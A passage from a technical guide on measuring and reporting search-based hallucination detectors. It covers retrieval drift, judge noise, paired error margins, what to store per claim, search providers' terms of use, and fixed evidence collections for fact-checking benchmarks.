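| Test items | 200 political claims | one list of over 600 claims | 2,000 questions from each of two collections |
| Date limit on pages | before the claim | before the list's publication | none described |
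| Jaccard overlap of addresses | 0.48 after a week, 0.30 after two months | not given | 0.47 (TriviaQA), 0.40 (HotpotQA) |
| Result of the first run | 33.0% accuracy | – | 16% and 18% errors among accepted verdicts |
| Result of the later run | 33.5% after a week, 29.5% after two months | accuracy within 0.5 points of the first run | 15% and 18% errors among accepted verdicts |

The error rates in the last column are for a detector set to allow at most 20% errors among the verdicts it accepts. Under this limit, it accepted every TriviaQA verdict in both runs, and 74% of HotpotQA verdicts in the first run and 72% in the second. Badshah and colleagues also tried limits from 5% to 25%, and the error rate never changed by more than about one percentage point between runs. The share of accepted verdicts changed more. With a 10% limit, it rose from 63% to 68% on TriviaQA, so the new pages made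 the judge confident about more answers.

Overlap is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of different pages across both lists, so an overlap of 0.30 doesn't mean that 70% of the pages disappeared. Two lists of 13 pages that share six contain 20 different pages, which gives an overlap of 6/20 = 0.30, even though nearly half of each list also appears in the other. By the same arithmetic, about 65% of the pages that Chen and colleagues first retrieved were still in the results after a week, and about 46% after two months.

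Ranking noise accounts for some of this loss, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Badshah and colleagues report an immediate repeat that would show how much. The overlap of 0.78 between simultaneous Google searches suggests the noise's share could be substantial. It would therefore be better to present the overlap after three months next to the overlap after a few seconds.

An evidence cutoff doesn't keep the evidence the same, even if it works perfectly, because pages can drop out of the results even if nobody publishes anything new on the subject. Chen and colleagues accepted only pages published before each claim. If their date filter worked, newly published pages can't explain the fall from 0.48 to 0.30, so Bing must have changed which older pages it stored or how it ranked them.

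When Badshah and colleagues also took rank into account, the overlap was 0.30 on TriviaQA and 0.24 on HotpotQA, so many of the pages that stayed in the top three had changed position.

### What the stable totals show

The three results look alike, but they support different conclusions.

Badshah and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of stability, because their judge depended on the search results. Search raised its accuracy from 71% to 84% on TriviaQA and from 58% to 76% on HotpotQA, so its error rate should have risen if the new pages had been much worse than the old ones. They conclude that drift changed which pages the engine returned more than it changed the quality of the evidence. This is plausible for trivia, since many pages state the same long-settled fact and one can replace another.

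The same explanation suggests that drift would reduce accuracy more on questions about obscure subjects. If only one or two pages mention a fact, losing one of them can leave the judge with no evidence. The rerun didn't include PopQA, a collection with many such questions. Search helped this judge most on PopQA, raising its accuracy from 44% to 88%.

The evidence had less effect in the test by Chen and colleagues, where searching raised accuracy from 25.5% to 33.0%. Even useless pages would probably have lowered accuracy by only seven or eight points. Annotators who read the detector's best summaries could not answer 36% of the questions needed to check the claims. If neither the old pages nor the new ones settle a claim, the verdict will rarely change.

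Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant change, and the share of ratings within one step of the correct one hardly moved (74.5%, 74.0% and 73.5%). But accuracy fell from 33.0% to 29.5% after two months, and if the drop is real, the detector lost almost half of what it had gained from searching. A test with 200 claims can easily miss a loss of this size. If one claim in five had changed between right and wrong, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about six points, which is more than the 3.5-point drop.

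Zhuang's result is the hardest to interpret. The rerun covered only one of the lists that PASS-FC was tested on, and without a figure for the overlap, it is unclear how much the evidence had changed. The rerun was at least realistic, because it repeated the whole experiment and not just the search.

These findings justify some confidence in accuracy figures for settled facts over two or three months. They don't extend to recent news, to numbers that change every week, or to the longer periods over which leaderboards compare models. All three reruns took place before September 2026, when Google began returning wrong results to some scrapers.

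### Changes that cancel out

All three reruns report totals, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Suppose a detector checks the same 1,000 labelled claims in January and April, and 40 verdicts change from right to wrong while 40 change from wrong to right. Accuracy is the same in both months, but 8% of the verdicts differ.

An operator can calculate how precisely such a test measures the change in accuracy. If w verdicts turn wrong and r turn right among n claims, then

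change in accuracy = (r − w)/n

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(r + w − (r − w)²/n) / n

In the example, the change is 0 and the margin is 1.96 × √80 / 1,000, or about 1.8 percentage points. This margin is paired because it compares each claim with itself across the two runs. Treating the runs as separate samples of 1,000 claims would give a margin of 3.5 points at an accuracy of 80%.

The example is therefore good evidence that average accuracy on claims of this kind moved by less than two points. That may be enough for someone estimating an average over thousands of claims, but not for a journalist who checked one sentence in January and would get the opposite answer in April.

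The changes may also vary by subject. If the 40 verdicts that turned wrong were all about current politics and the 40 that turned right were all about geography, the detector would be less accurate than before on a new set of political claims. Counting w and r separately for each subject would reveal this.

The formula shows why we can't tell from the total how many verdicts changed in Zhuang's rerun. A half-point drop on that list is about three claims, which could mean that three verdicts turned wrong and none turned right, or that 33 turned wrong and 30 turned right.

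The same method works when a detector scores a model's new output, which has no labels. The operator counts the claims that changed from supported to unsupported and those that changed the other way. Both runs have to use the same stored list of claims, since a detector may extract different claims from the same text each time.

McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired results, compares w with r and ignores the claims that stayed right or stayed wrong. With 80 changes, the split has to reach about 50 to 30 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Small tests have little power. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* that with ten changes, the split must be at least nine to one.

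### How much the judge changes on its own

The study by Pavlíček and colleagues also directly measures judge noise. They checked 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The evidence came from stored collections, so no search engine could affect the result. The judge was an open Qwen model with nine billion parameters, running on the researchers' own server. They fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word. In principle, these settings produce the same answer every time.

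When the same experiment was run again, the judge received the same request for each of the 293 claims as in the first run, but gave a different verdict on 20 of them, or 6.8%. Eleven of these verdicts switched between right and wrong, and the other nine changed from one wrong label to another. Accuracy changed by only one claim in each of the three datasets because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

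A second test used much larger collections, including FEVER's full snapshot of Wikipedia. Of 292 identical requests, 32 (11%) led to a different verdict. Over all 293 claims, 11 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, a net gain of one correct verdict. Accuracy changed more on individual datasets, rising from 62.0% to 66.0% on FEVER and falling from 57.0% to 51.6% on FEVER 2.0.

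That last drop occurred with unchanged evidence, yet it is larger than any change in accuracy in the three reruns with live search. The sample was small (93 claims), and none of the net differences was statistically significant. A fall of three or four points between two runs on a short list of claims therefore does not prove retrieval drift.

Judge noise also varies, so an operator can't measure it once and assume it will stay the same. Two consecutive runs on another 714 claims gave identical replies for every claim. So did two runs on the original 293 claims, one in reverse order, although 32 of their verdicts differed from those of an earlier run. According to its logs, the server reused stored results from earlier requests, and in the main experiment it reloaded the model about a hundred times an hour. Pavlíček and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the noise, but they didn't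 isolate the cause.

An operator who sends each request twice in a row may get identical verdicts both times and still get different ones a week later. Repeating the requests on different days, or after restarting the server, is a better test. Users of a commercial model can't see or control the server, so they can only repeat requests on different days.

The order of the evidence can also affect verdicts. In one comparison, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the judge the same set of passages for 99 of 100 AVeriTeC claims, but in a different order for 31. Accuracy was 65.0% with one order and 61.0% with the other. Some of this difference may be judge noise, since identical requests also gave different verdicts. Still, the difference is a reason to store search results in their original order and to treat a Jaccard overlap of 1 with some caution, because Jaccard overlap ignores order.

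### A judge that shifted during one run

Verdicts can also shift within a single long run. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested how often language models invent references. A program first looked up each reference in scholarly and legal databases. A second language model then searched the web for 31,980 references that the program couldn't confirm and labelled each one real, fabricated or unverifiable. This second model works much like a search-based hallucination detector that checks only whether publications exist.

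The records had no timestamps, but the judge appended each verdict to a file, so their order was known. Naboulsi divided the file into three periods by how much checking the judge reported.

| References, in order of judging | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable | No checking reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| Next 7,500 | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
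| Last 7,980 | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The share of references labelled fabricated rose by 12 points after the first period and stayed there. A change in the references can't easily explain this, because the mix of models, subjects and prompts was almost the same throughout, never differing from the average by more than 1.3 points. The fabricated share also rose among references for which the judge reported some checking, from 37.5% to 52.4% between the first two periods, so the rise wasn't simply due to the judge guessing when it hadn't searched. In the third period, the judge again checked nearly every reference, but its verdicts didn't return to their earlier pattern. Naboulsi could not establish the cause.

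Naboulsi had the judge recheck 500 of the references, half from each of the first two periods, using identical prompts. After weighting the sample to match the full set, Naboulsi found that 17% of verdicts from the first period and 16% from the second had changed. The judge searched the live web each time, so these figures combine ranking noise, retrieval drift and judge noise.

In the unweighted sample, 81 verdicts changed between runs. Of these, 72 moved to or from "unverifiable", and only nine switched between "real" and "fabricated". If "fabricated" and "unverifiable" had counted as one label, only 27 of the 500 verdicts would have changed. A detector with three possible verdicts can therefore look less stable than one with two, even if its searches are just as reliable, so operators should report changes to and from "unverifiable" separately.

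If the judge had checked all of one language model's references before starting on the next model's, the shift could have made the later model appear to invent 12 percentage points more of its references. But each period contained a similar mix of models and prompts, so the shift affected them to a similar degree. Naboulsi tested for differences in its effect and found no clear sign of any between stages of training (p = 0.83) or between prompts (p = 0.12). A related test, based on how much checking the judge reported, did find a difference between prompts, but that measure depends partly on how hard each reference was to check.

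An operator comparing several models can get the same protection by shuffling the models' claims together before the detector starts. Repeating a few control claims at regular intervals would also reveal a shift before the run ends.

### Telling drift from judge noise

An operator who saved the claims, queries and evidence from an earlier run can separate the causes of differences between runs by changing one thing at a time.

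1. Run the judge on the stored evidence twice, on different days. The verdicts that differ between these two runs measure judge noise.
2. Compare these verdicts with the original ones. The evidence is the same, so a much larger difference than in step 1 means that the judge itself has changed, for example because its provider updated the model.
3. Send each stored query twice at the same time. The overlap between the two new lists measures ranking noise.
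4. Compare the new lists with the stored ones. If the overlap is clearly lower than in step 3, the results have drifted.
5. Run the judge on the fresh evidence and on the stored evidence in the same session, with the two sets in random order. If more verdicts differ than in step 1, the new evidence is probably responsible for the excess.

Suppose an operator does this with 500 claims. The two runs on stored evidence differ on 30 verdicts, and the first of them differs from the original run on 33. These counts are close, so the judge is noisy but doesn't seem to have changed. The verdicts on fresh and stored evidence differ on 75 claims, which is 45 more than the 30 expected from judge noise, so the new evidence changed roughly 9% of the verdicts. This is only an estimate, because some verdicts would have changed for either reason.

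If the first run on stored evidence had instead differed from the original on 80 verdicts, the judge would have changed more than its noise explains. The new score would then not be comparable with the old one, even if the search engine had returned exactly the same pages.

To find out which claims were affected by the change in evidence, the operator can have the judge check each of the 75 claims five more times with each set of evidence. If the judge returns "supported" every time with the old pages and "refuted" every time with the new ones, the new evidence changed the verdict. If it returns both verdicts with each set, the claim is a borderline case for this judge, and a single verdict on it is unreliable.

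The first two steps need no searches, only runs of the judge. They are worth doing first because high judge noise can hide all but large effects of drift. If the noise is high, the operator can use the majority verdict of several runs in every comparison. This reduces random variation, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

Detectors such as SAFE base each query on earlier results, so drift in those results can change later queries. Resending the stored queries misses this effect, so these detectors also need a full rerun in which they write new queries. Because the language model's phrasing of queries varies randomly, the operator should do the full rerun twice on the same day and compare the difference between those two runs with their difference from the original.

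## Recording and reporting a run so that others can check it

Saved evidence lets an operator find out why two runs differ. It also lets other people check a published score, but how much they can check depends on what the operator kept and is allowed to share.

### Three ways to check a run

| Check | What a second group needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the scores | Claims, verdicts and any reference labels | Whether the arithmetic is right, and how the score changes under other counting rules |
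| Rerun the judge | The exact text that the judge read, in the same order | Whether the verdicts follow from the evidence, and how much they depend on the judge |
| Repeat the searches | Claims, queries and settings, and access to the provider | Whether the conclusion holds with the pages that the engine returns now |

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) audited the sources that chatbots cite. The researchers put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with built-in search and fetched the pages that the models cited. They then had GPT-4o-mini rate how well each page supported the sentence citing it, and whether the page was a suitable kind of source. A search-based detector has a similar judging step, but it judges search results instead of the chatbot's own citations.

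The share of answers with at least one faulty citation is given as up to 96% in the paper's abstract but up to 90% in its introduction. The highest figure for any model in the detailed results is 96.1%, so the abstract is probably right. The researchers published the ratings of all 761,495 citations they could evaluate, so anyone can check which figure is correct on an ordinary computer, without paying for searches or a judge.

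Recomputing a score can't reveal a wrong verdict, though. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, citing a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave the sentence the lowest rating, "fabricated", because the figure doesn't appear on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4%, so another judge could reasonably have accepted the claim. Readers can see this only because the paper prints an excerpt from the page, and for most of the other citations they have just the rating.

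Of the three checks, only repeating the searches shows whether a finding still holds. But if the new result differs, the old one may still have been correct for the pages available at the time. Some evidence also disappears for good. GPT-5 cited a US government climate report whose website had shut down in June 2025, so the researchers couldn't rate that citation. Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations led to pages that no longer existed or were inaccessible.

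### What to store for each claim

*VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that suits most detectors. The benchmark has 600 questions about images, which a model answers through repeated searches. The questions and answers stay fixed. For each live search, the researchers separately record the provider, time and query, along with the rank, address, title and snippet of each result. If an answer could change over time, the question includes a date.

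Each text search goes through Serper and returns three results. A program cuts the text of each page at 30,000 characters, and a fixed model summarises it. Serper gives no version number for Google's ranking, so the time of the search is the best substitute. That time has to be exact because Google updated its ranking several times in 2026 alone.

A detector's record also needs the claim, the judge and the verdict. Here is an invented example.

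| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world. |
| Origin | Model A, answer 412, written on 30 November 2026 |
| Provider and settings | Brave web search, 3 results, moderate safe-search filter, plan with storage rights |
| Location and language | United States, English |
| Time of search | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Query as sent | tallest building in the world |
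| Ranked addresses | 1. encyclopedia.example/burj-khalifa<br>2. news.example/jeddah-tower<br>3. forum.example/skyscrapers |
| Snippets | 1. "The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is the world's tallest building"<br>2. "will be the world's tallest building when it is finished"<br>3. "Which tower is the tallest now?" |
| Page text | 1. 18,240 characters, hash 7c1e…b09a<br>2. cut at 30,000 characters, hash e45d…21f7<br>3. none |
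| Failed fetches | 3. site refused access, two attempts |
| Judge | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, temperature 0, instructions version 3, evidence in ranked order |
| Verdict | supported, with the judge's full reply |

For a detector like SAFE, which searches several times per claim, the run record needs a separate set of search fields for each query, in the order the detector sent them.

The hash is a short code that a program computes from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small edit almost certainly gives a different one. If the operator can't publish a page, a second group can fetch it again and compare hashes to check whether the text is the same. The operator should compute the hash from the extracted text, because a new advertisement would change the hash of the full page. A mismatch shows that the text has changed, but not whether the change matters to the claim.

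The record should give the judge model's full name, including its dated version. A provider can point a general name such as "gpt-4o-mini" to a newer model, and readers could then no longer tell which model was the judge.

Failed fetches belong in the record because some kinds of source fail more often than others. Seo and colleagues retrieved 231,105 pages, which is 58% of the 396,670 different addresses counted in the paper's main text, but 53% of the 435,411 attempted addresses given in its notes on reproducibility. The larger number may include duplicates that they later merged. Forums and question-and-answer sites failed most often, mainly because they block automated programs, and their share of the sources fell from 16.6% before fetching to 8.6% afterwards. The researchers therefore expect their figure for unsuitable sources to be too low.

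Selvam and Ghosh compared three search providers using a commercial page reader, which failed in only 28 of 360 attempts. They logged each failure and a hash of every page they retrieved. The two studies' failure rates aren't directly comparable, because one study let an agent choose which pages to open and the other tried every cited page. Still, the rates show that a detector's evidence can depend on the program that fetches the pages as well as on the search engine.

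Operators need to set a rule in advance for handling retries and unusable replies. Otherwise, they could repeat a search until they got the verdict they wanted. One of Selvam and Ghosh's runs with Tavily failed and had to start again, so their log has 101 entries for 100 questions. Their analysis uses the latest valid entry for each question. They also excluded 40 of the judge's 6,909 labels as invalid instead of counting them as negative.

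### What the terms of use allow

The contract with a search provider may forbid an operator to keep this record. Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 11 February, forbid customers to "store, cache, or create a database of Search Results", except for transient storage that their application needs to operate. Customers may not redistribute the results either. When the agreement ends, they must erase any results they still hold, and Brave can end it with ten days' notice.

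Another clause forbids Brave's customers to use the results to "create, evaluate, train" or "benchmark" AI models. The list ends with "or otherwise improve", so the clause may cover only work meant to improve a model. But its literal wording also covers a detector that scores chatbots, so a research group should ask Brave for written permission before starting work.

According to Brave's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, its "Data for AI" plan lets customers store results, while its standard plans do not. A separately signed order form also takes precedence over the general terms. Permission to store results doesn't include permission to publish them, so an operator who wants to do both should ask for both permissions.

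Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) forbid users to "copy, store, cache, archive, or create a database of Output" or to redistribute it, with no exception for transient storage. Customers who use the service through an enterprise product such as Azure Foundry have separate terms.

An April 2024 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* barred customers, with some exceptions, from storing, caching, copying or analysing answers that Google's models base on search results. *Grounding with Google Searchの再整理*, a developer's notes on the service by Kakei, quotes one exception from Google Cloud's service terms. It lets customers keep the text of displayed answers, without the links, for up to 30 days to evaluate and improve the display. A record kept under that exception would lack the source addresses, and the operator would have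 to delete it before a rerun two months later.

A reseller such as Serper has its own terms, which may differ from the search engine's. Either company can change its terms, so the operator should save dated copies of the versions that applied to the run.

Website owners also have rights in their pages, and a search provider's permission to store snippets doesn't cover the full text, which the operator usually downloads from the sites themselves. An operator can most easily publish its own material: the claims, queries, settings, times, verdicts and hashes. Brave's terms, for example, leave ownership of the queries with the customer. The ranked addresses, however, are part of the search results, so publishing them may require permission.

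### What two research groups released

Selvam and Ghosh released their code, settings, instructions to the models, correctness labels and results for each question. To respect the providers' policies and other people's rights, they withheld the raw search results, snippets and page text, including the copies in the judge's prompts. Another group can recompute the main results from the released files and repeat the searches with its own accounts, but can't run a different judge on the original evidence.

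Seo and colleagues released the models' answers, the sentences with citations, the addresses of the sources and every rating. They withheld only the page text, because they couldn't check the terms of so many websites. They state that nobody can reproduce the full process exactly, since each model searches the live web as it writes its answer. But others can use the release to recompute the published figures exactly and to run the same process on other models or questions.

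The difference comes partly from what each group collected. Selvam and Ghosh bought search results, while Seo and colleagues collected chatbot answers that cited web addresses. Seo and colleagues concluded from the terms of all five model providers that customers own these answers and may share them for research. Anyone who follows this example should also check the terms for the search feature, because Google has had separate rules for answers based on search.

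A second group could use the released addresses to download the pages again and rerun the judge. This would only approximate the original test, because pages change and some have disappeared. The main data file gives the length of each page's text but no hash, so the group couldn't be sure which pages were still the same. Including hashes would have solved this without publishing the text.

### Why a cache can't score a new model

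A cache saves the results of each query and returns them when a program sends the same query again. This works well for a fixed list of labelled claims with stored queries. Every query in a later run is already in the cache, so the operator can test a new judge on the same evidence without paying for searches.

When the detector scores a new model's output, it generates new queries for claims that no earlier model made. The cache has no results for these queries, so the detector has to search the live web.

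Suppose the operator scored the old model in January and scores the new one in June. Only 150 of the new model's 1,000 claims match cached ones, so the other 850 go to live search. Live search in June supports three percentage points fewer claims than it would have in January, which lowers the new model's score by about 2.5 points even if it is as accurate as the old one.

The same question can also lead to different queries. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, run at a temperature of zero, the model's first query was identical with all three providers for only 74 of the 100 questions, even though it hadn't yet received any search results. Later queries can vary more because they also depend on earlier results.

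Storing evidence by claim instead of by query avoids this problem, but the operator then has to decide when two claims are the same. A page that confirms "The Burj Khalifa opened in January 2010" may not give the day, in which case it can't confirm "The Burj Khalifa opened on 4 January 2010". The safest rule is to share evidence only between claims with the same meaning, date and level of detail.

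Saved verdicts need an even stricter rule, which is to reuse one only if the judge would receive exactly the same text. Selvam and Ghosh reused some of their judge's labels when the question and address matched, even though the snippet might have been different. When they later repeated part of the analysis with one independently judged result for each question and address, Brave's ratio of contradicting to supporting results fell from 0.92 to 0.80, but the order of the three providers stayed the same. The recount also removed repeated results, so reused labels may explain only some of the change.

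### Comparing two models fairly

Since the evidence can't stay fixed, a fair comparison has to expose both models to the same changes.

1. Give both models the same questions, and save their answers with the dates. Use the same program to extract claims from both sets.
2. Merge the claims that both models made. Search once for each shared claim and use the same evidence and verdict for both models.
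3. Shuffle the remaining claims together and search for them in that order, so that any change halfway through affects both models about equally.
4. Repeat the searches and the judging on several days, and report every score as well as the average.
5. If the old model already has a published score, score it again in the same run as the new one.

Running all the searches within a short period helps, but it doesn't replace shuffling. Seo and colleagues collected all their answers within 15 days and found that each of their main measures differed by at most five percentage points between the two halves of that period. The share of citations that misrepresented their source ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models, so a five-point shift couldn't explain the whole range. But the two Anthropic models differed by less than one point, and a comparison that close could easily be wrong if most of one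 model's answers came from the first week and most of the other's from the second.

He and colleagues ran each question five times and averaged the results. If all the runs take place on one day, however, they can't show how much the score would change over a month.

Rescoring the old model's saved answers lets the operator compare it with the new model under the same conditions. Suppose the old model scored 78% in January and the new model scores 77% in June. If the old model's answers get only 74% when rescored in June, the new model is three points ahead, although the original scores put it one point behind. The operator can't simply add four points to every June score, because the new model makes different claims, and whatever lowered the old model's score may have affected them more or less.

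The paired margin for two runs on the same claims doesn't apply here, since the two models make different claims. But they answer the same questions, so the operator can pair their scores by question. Let dᵢ be the new model's score on question i minus the old model's, let s be the standard deviation of these differences, and let n be the number of questions. Then

average lead = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

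95% margin ≈ 1.96 × s/√n

With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is 2.8 points, so a three-point lead is only just distinguishable from zero. This margin covers the choice of questions and some of the random variation within the run, but not later changes in the search engine.

### Why last year's score doesn't belong beside today's

Listing last year's score next to today's on a leaderboard is the same mistake as comparing 78% with 77% in the example. Seo and colleagues warn that their rankings could reverse within three months, because chatbots with search change from week to week. They published the model names and collection dates so that nobody would treat the rankings as permanent.

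Last year's table can still show which model did better at that time, if all the models in it went through the same test. To add a new model, the operator has to score at least some of the old ones again. An archive of answers is therefore more useful than an archive of scores, because a detector needs only the saved answers to score an old model again, even one that its developer has withdrawn.

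The archive also has to keep the date of each answer. Without it, the old model loses points for events that happened after it answered, which makes the new model's improvement look larger than it is.

### A checklist for reading a published score

- Do the researchers name the search provider, its settings and the dates of the searches, or only mention "web search"?
- Do they give the judge's exact version, and did they compare its verdicts with those of people?
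- How does the score count undecided claims, and how many are there?
- How many pages failed to load, and which kinds of site did they come from?
- If the test used claims with known answers, did the researchers keep out later pages, published fact-checks and copies of the test?
- Did every model in the comparison go through the same provider in the same period, in mixed order?
- How many runs does the score come from, and is the lead larger than the variation between them?
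- If the comparison includes an older score, did the researchers score the older model again?
- Does the released material allow others to recompute the score, rerun the judge or repeat the searches?

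## Replacing live search with self-hosted search or a fixed collection

Shuffling claims and rescoring old answers make a comparison fairer, but the detector still depends on a company that can change or withdraw its search service. An operator who wants more control can run the search program themselves or search a fixed collection, a stored set of documents that stays the same for every run.

### Metasearch on the operator's own machine

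*FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026), a detector presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, runs its own copy of SearXNG, a free metasearch program that merges results from several engines.

1. A language model splits a chatbot's answer into claims.
2. The model writes two queries for each claim, which should give less one-sided evidence than a single query.
3. SearXNG, running on the operator's computer, sends the queries to Brave, Qwant, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Startpage, and FactSearch collects the snippets.
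4. The judge reads the snippets, labels the claim "factual" or "not factual", and explains why.

In a demonstration, FactSearch rejected a chatbot's statement that vaccines are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection, on the grounds that this depends on the disease and the vaccine. With an OpenAI model as judge, checking an answer with five claims costs about $0.018 in model fees, and the searches are free. Running an open Qwen model on the operator's own computer removes the model fees too.

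Fang and Mackenzie tested FactSearch on the 50 chatbot responses that Chern and colleagues had used for FacTool. A response counts as factual only if all its claims are factual.

| | FacTool, GPT-4 | FactSearch, GPT-4 | FactSearch, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on claims | 84.1% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| F1 on claims | 89.1 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| Accuracy on responses | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Precision on responses | 87.5% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
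| Recall on responses | 60.9% | 76.9% | 82.7% |

Fang and Mackenzie conclude that this kind of search can replace commercial APIs without a loss of accuracy. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because they copied FacTool's scores from the 2023 paper instead of running FacTool again. The two systems therefore differ in their instructions, number of queries and year of search, as well as in their search engines.

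They also seem to have checked different claims. Chern and colleagues labelled 233 claims, while Fang and Mackenzie report an average of 3.2 per response, or about 160 in total. FactSearch's accuracy of 91.07% is also impossible with 233 claims, since 212 correct verdicts would give 90.99% and 213 would give 91.42%.

On whole responses, the difference between 78% and 80% accuracy is one response out of 50. The 80% figure is also doubtful. FactSearch's precision and recall with GPT-4 are both 76.92%, so it wrongly accepted as many responses as it wrongly rejected. At 80% accuracy on 50 responses, there would be five errors of each kind. Precision and recall would then be 76.19% with 16 correct acceptances and 77.27% with 17, so no whole number of correct acceptances gives 76.92%.

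Fang and Mackenzie attribute FactSearch's lower response-level precision to stricter verdicts when sources conflict. Stricter verdicts would normally reduce recall, but recall rose. More likely, FactSearch accepts more responses than FacTool, including more wrong ones. A fair test would run one detector twice on the same stored claims with the same judge, changing only the search engine.

SearXNG has no index of its own, so all the evidence still comes from outside engines. Some of these rely on others, as DuckDuckGo does on Bing, and any of them can change its ranking or block automated queries. However, the operator can choose which engines to use, nobody can withdraw the SearXNG software, and the detector keeps working if one engine closes.

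Combining engines, however, adds a source of variation. If Brave responds to a query on Monday but blocks it on Friday, the merged results change even if every engine's ranking has stayed the same. Losing one engine could remove many results, since those of Google and Bing overlapped little in the test by Grossman and colleagues. Each run's record should therefore list which engines responded to each query.

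Fang and Mackenzie present FactSearch as more reproducible than detectors that use commercial search, but they don't report a repeated run that would test this. They acknowledge that its search results will vary over time even if the rest of the system stays the same, and that its coverage may be worse than a commercial engine's for subjects with little online material.

An operator who wants to do without outside search engines needs an index as well as a search program. Research institutions and computing centres have been building the European Open Web Index with EU funding since 2022 so that others can use it for their own search services. A dated copy would let an operator search the same pages again a year later. SAFE, FacTool, VeriScore and FactSearch don't use the Open Web Index, so their published accuracy doesn't apply to a detector that does.

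### How a fixed collection works

Live search results, R(q, t), depend on the query and the time of the search. With a fixed collection, the same query always returns the same results, R(q), as long as the search program doesn't change. Building a fixed collection takes four steps.

1. Collect pages, either by crawling the web or by saving the results of many searches.
2. Extract the text, remove duplicates, and store each page with its address and date.
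3. Split long pages into passages, if the judge will read only extracts.
4. Build an index, so that a program can find relevant passages without reading them all.

The two common ways to search such an index are keyword search and embedding search. Keyword search finds passages that contain the words of the query. Its standard ranking formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for passage length. Embedding search uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It can match "tallest building" with "highest skyscraper", even though they share no words.

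Many systems combine the two. Pavlíček and colleagues did so with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by its rank in both lists:

score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

Suppose passage A ranks first by keyword and fourth by embedding, and passage B ranks second in both lists. With ranks counted from 1, A scores 0.0320 and B scores 0.0323, so B is placed above A.

To get the same results later, the operator has to keep the embedding model and the finished index as well as the documents. Large collections usually rely on approximate search, which saves time by not comparing the query with every vector. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) reports that its approximate search returned between 90% and 95% of the ten results an exhaustive search would have found, depending on a speed setting. If the index is rebuilt, the search might miss different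 results than it did before.

A fixed collection does nothing about judge noise, though, so some verdicts can still change between runs.

### Storing pages for each claim

The best-known collection made for fact-checking comes from AVeriTeC. For the original dataset, annotators broke each claim into questions and answered them using web pages. The researchers saved these pages in the Internet Archive in case the originals disappeared, according to *AVeriTeC*.

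A fixed collection also needs irrelevant pages, or the test would be too easy. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues built a larger collection for a competition because Google's search fees would have kept some teams out (*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 2024). For each claim, ChatGPT wrote queries based on the claim and on the annotators' questions and answers. Other queries changed a name, date or event to bring in plausible but irrelevant pages. The researchers limited the searches to pages from before the claim, saved everything on the first page of Google's results, and added the pages the annotators had used.

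The collection has an average of 955 documents per claim, each about 6,100 tokens long, so a detector still has to search through about 5.8 million tokens for each claim. Teams could use the collection, a live search engine or both. Among the 15 teams that described their systems, 12 used the collection and three used Google. The best system that used the collection scored 63%, while the best that used Google scored 48% and placed fifth among the 21 entries.

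This difference doesn't measure the quality of the store, because the teams also used different models and methods. The scoring also favoured the store, because a correct verdict counted only if the team's evidence was close enough in wording to the annotators' evidence, which the store was meant to contain. A team that proved the same point with a different page might receive no credit.

The store was also flawed because it contained published fact-checks for some claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later released a version without them, so a score on this store is meaningful only if the paper names the version.

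The other fault was missing text. One team found that, for 297 of 500 claims (59%), text extraction had failed on at least one page that the annotators had relied on. Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar problem in a different part of the dataset, where 60 of 99 claims (61%) lacked at least one cited page. A page that fails to load during a live search may load later, but a gap in a fixed collection affects every detector that uses the collection until someone fills it.

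*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) extends the method to claims that come with pictures. Its store includes images and pages related to the pictures.

These stores work well for comparing judges or search methods on the same labelled claims. Researchers can't use them to score a new model's output, because a new claim has no stored pages. Building the stores also still depended on a search company, since the organisers of both competitions used Google's API. The stored pages reflect Google's index and ranking at that time, and anyone who builds a similar store today needs a provider whose terms allow it.

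### Changing the search program but not the documents

A fixed collection lets researchers test how much the ranking method matters when the documents stay the same, which they can't do with a commercial engine. The clearest results come from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents, which answer hard questions by searching many times. *BrowseComp-Plus* started with 1,266 questions from an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp, which had answers but no evidence pages.

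1. OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and searched the web for supporting pages. It produced usable evidence for 1,142 questions.
2. The researchers downloaded the pages and dropped 137 questions for which at least one page failed to load.
3. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages supported every part of the answer, and searched for replacements where they didn't. This left 830 questions.
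4. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries. The researchers sent these to Google through SerpApi and saved the results as distracting pages.

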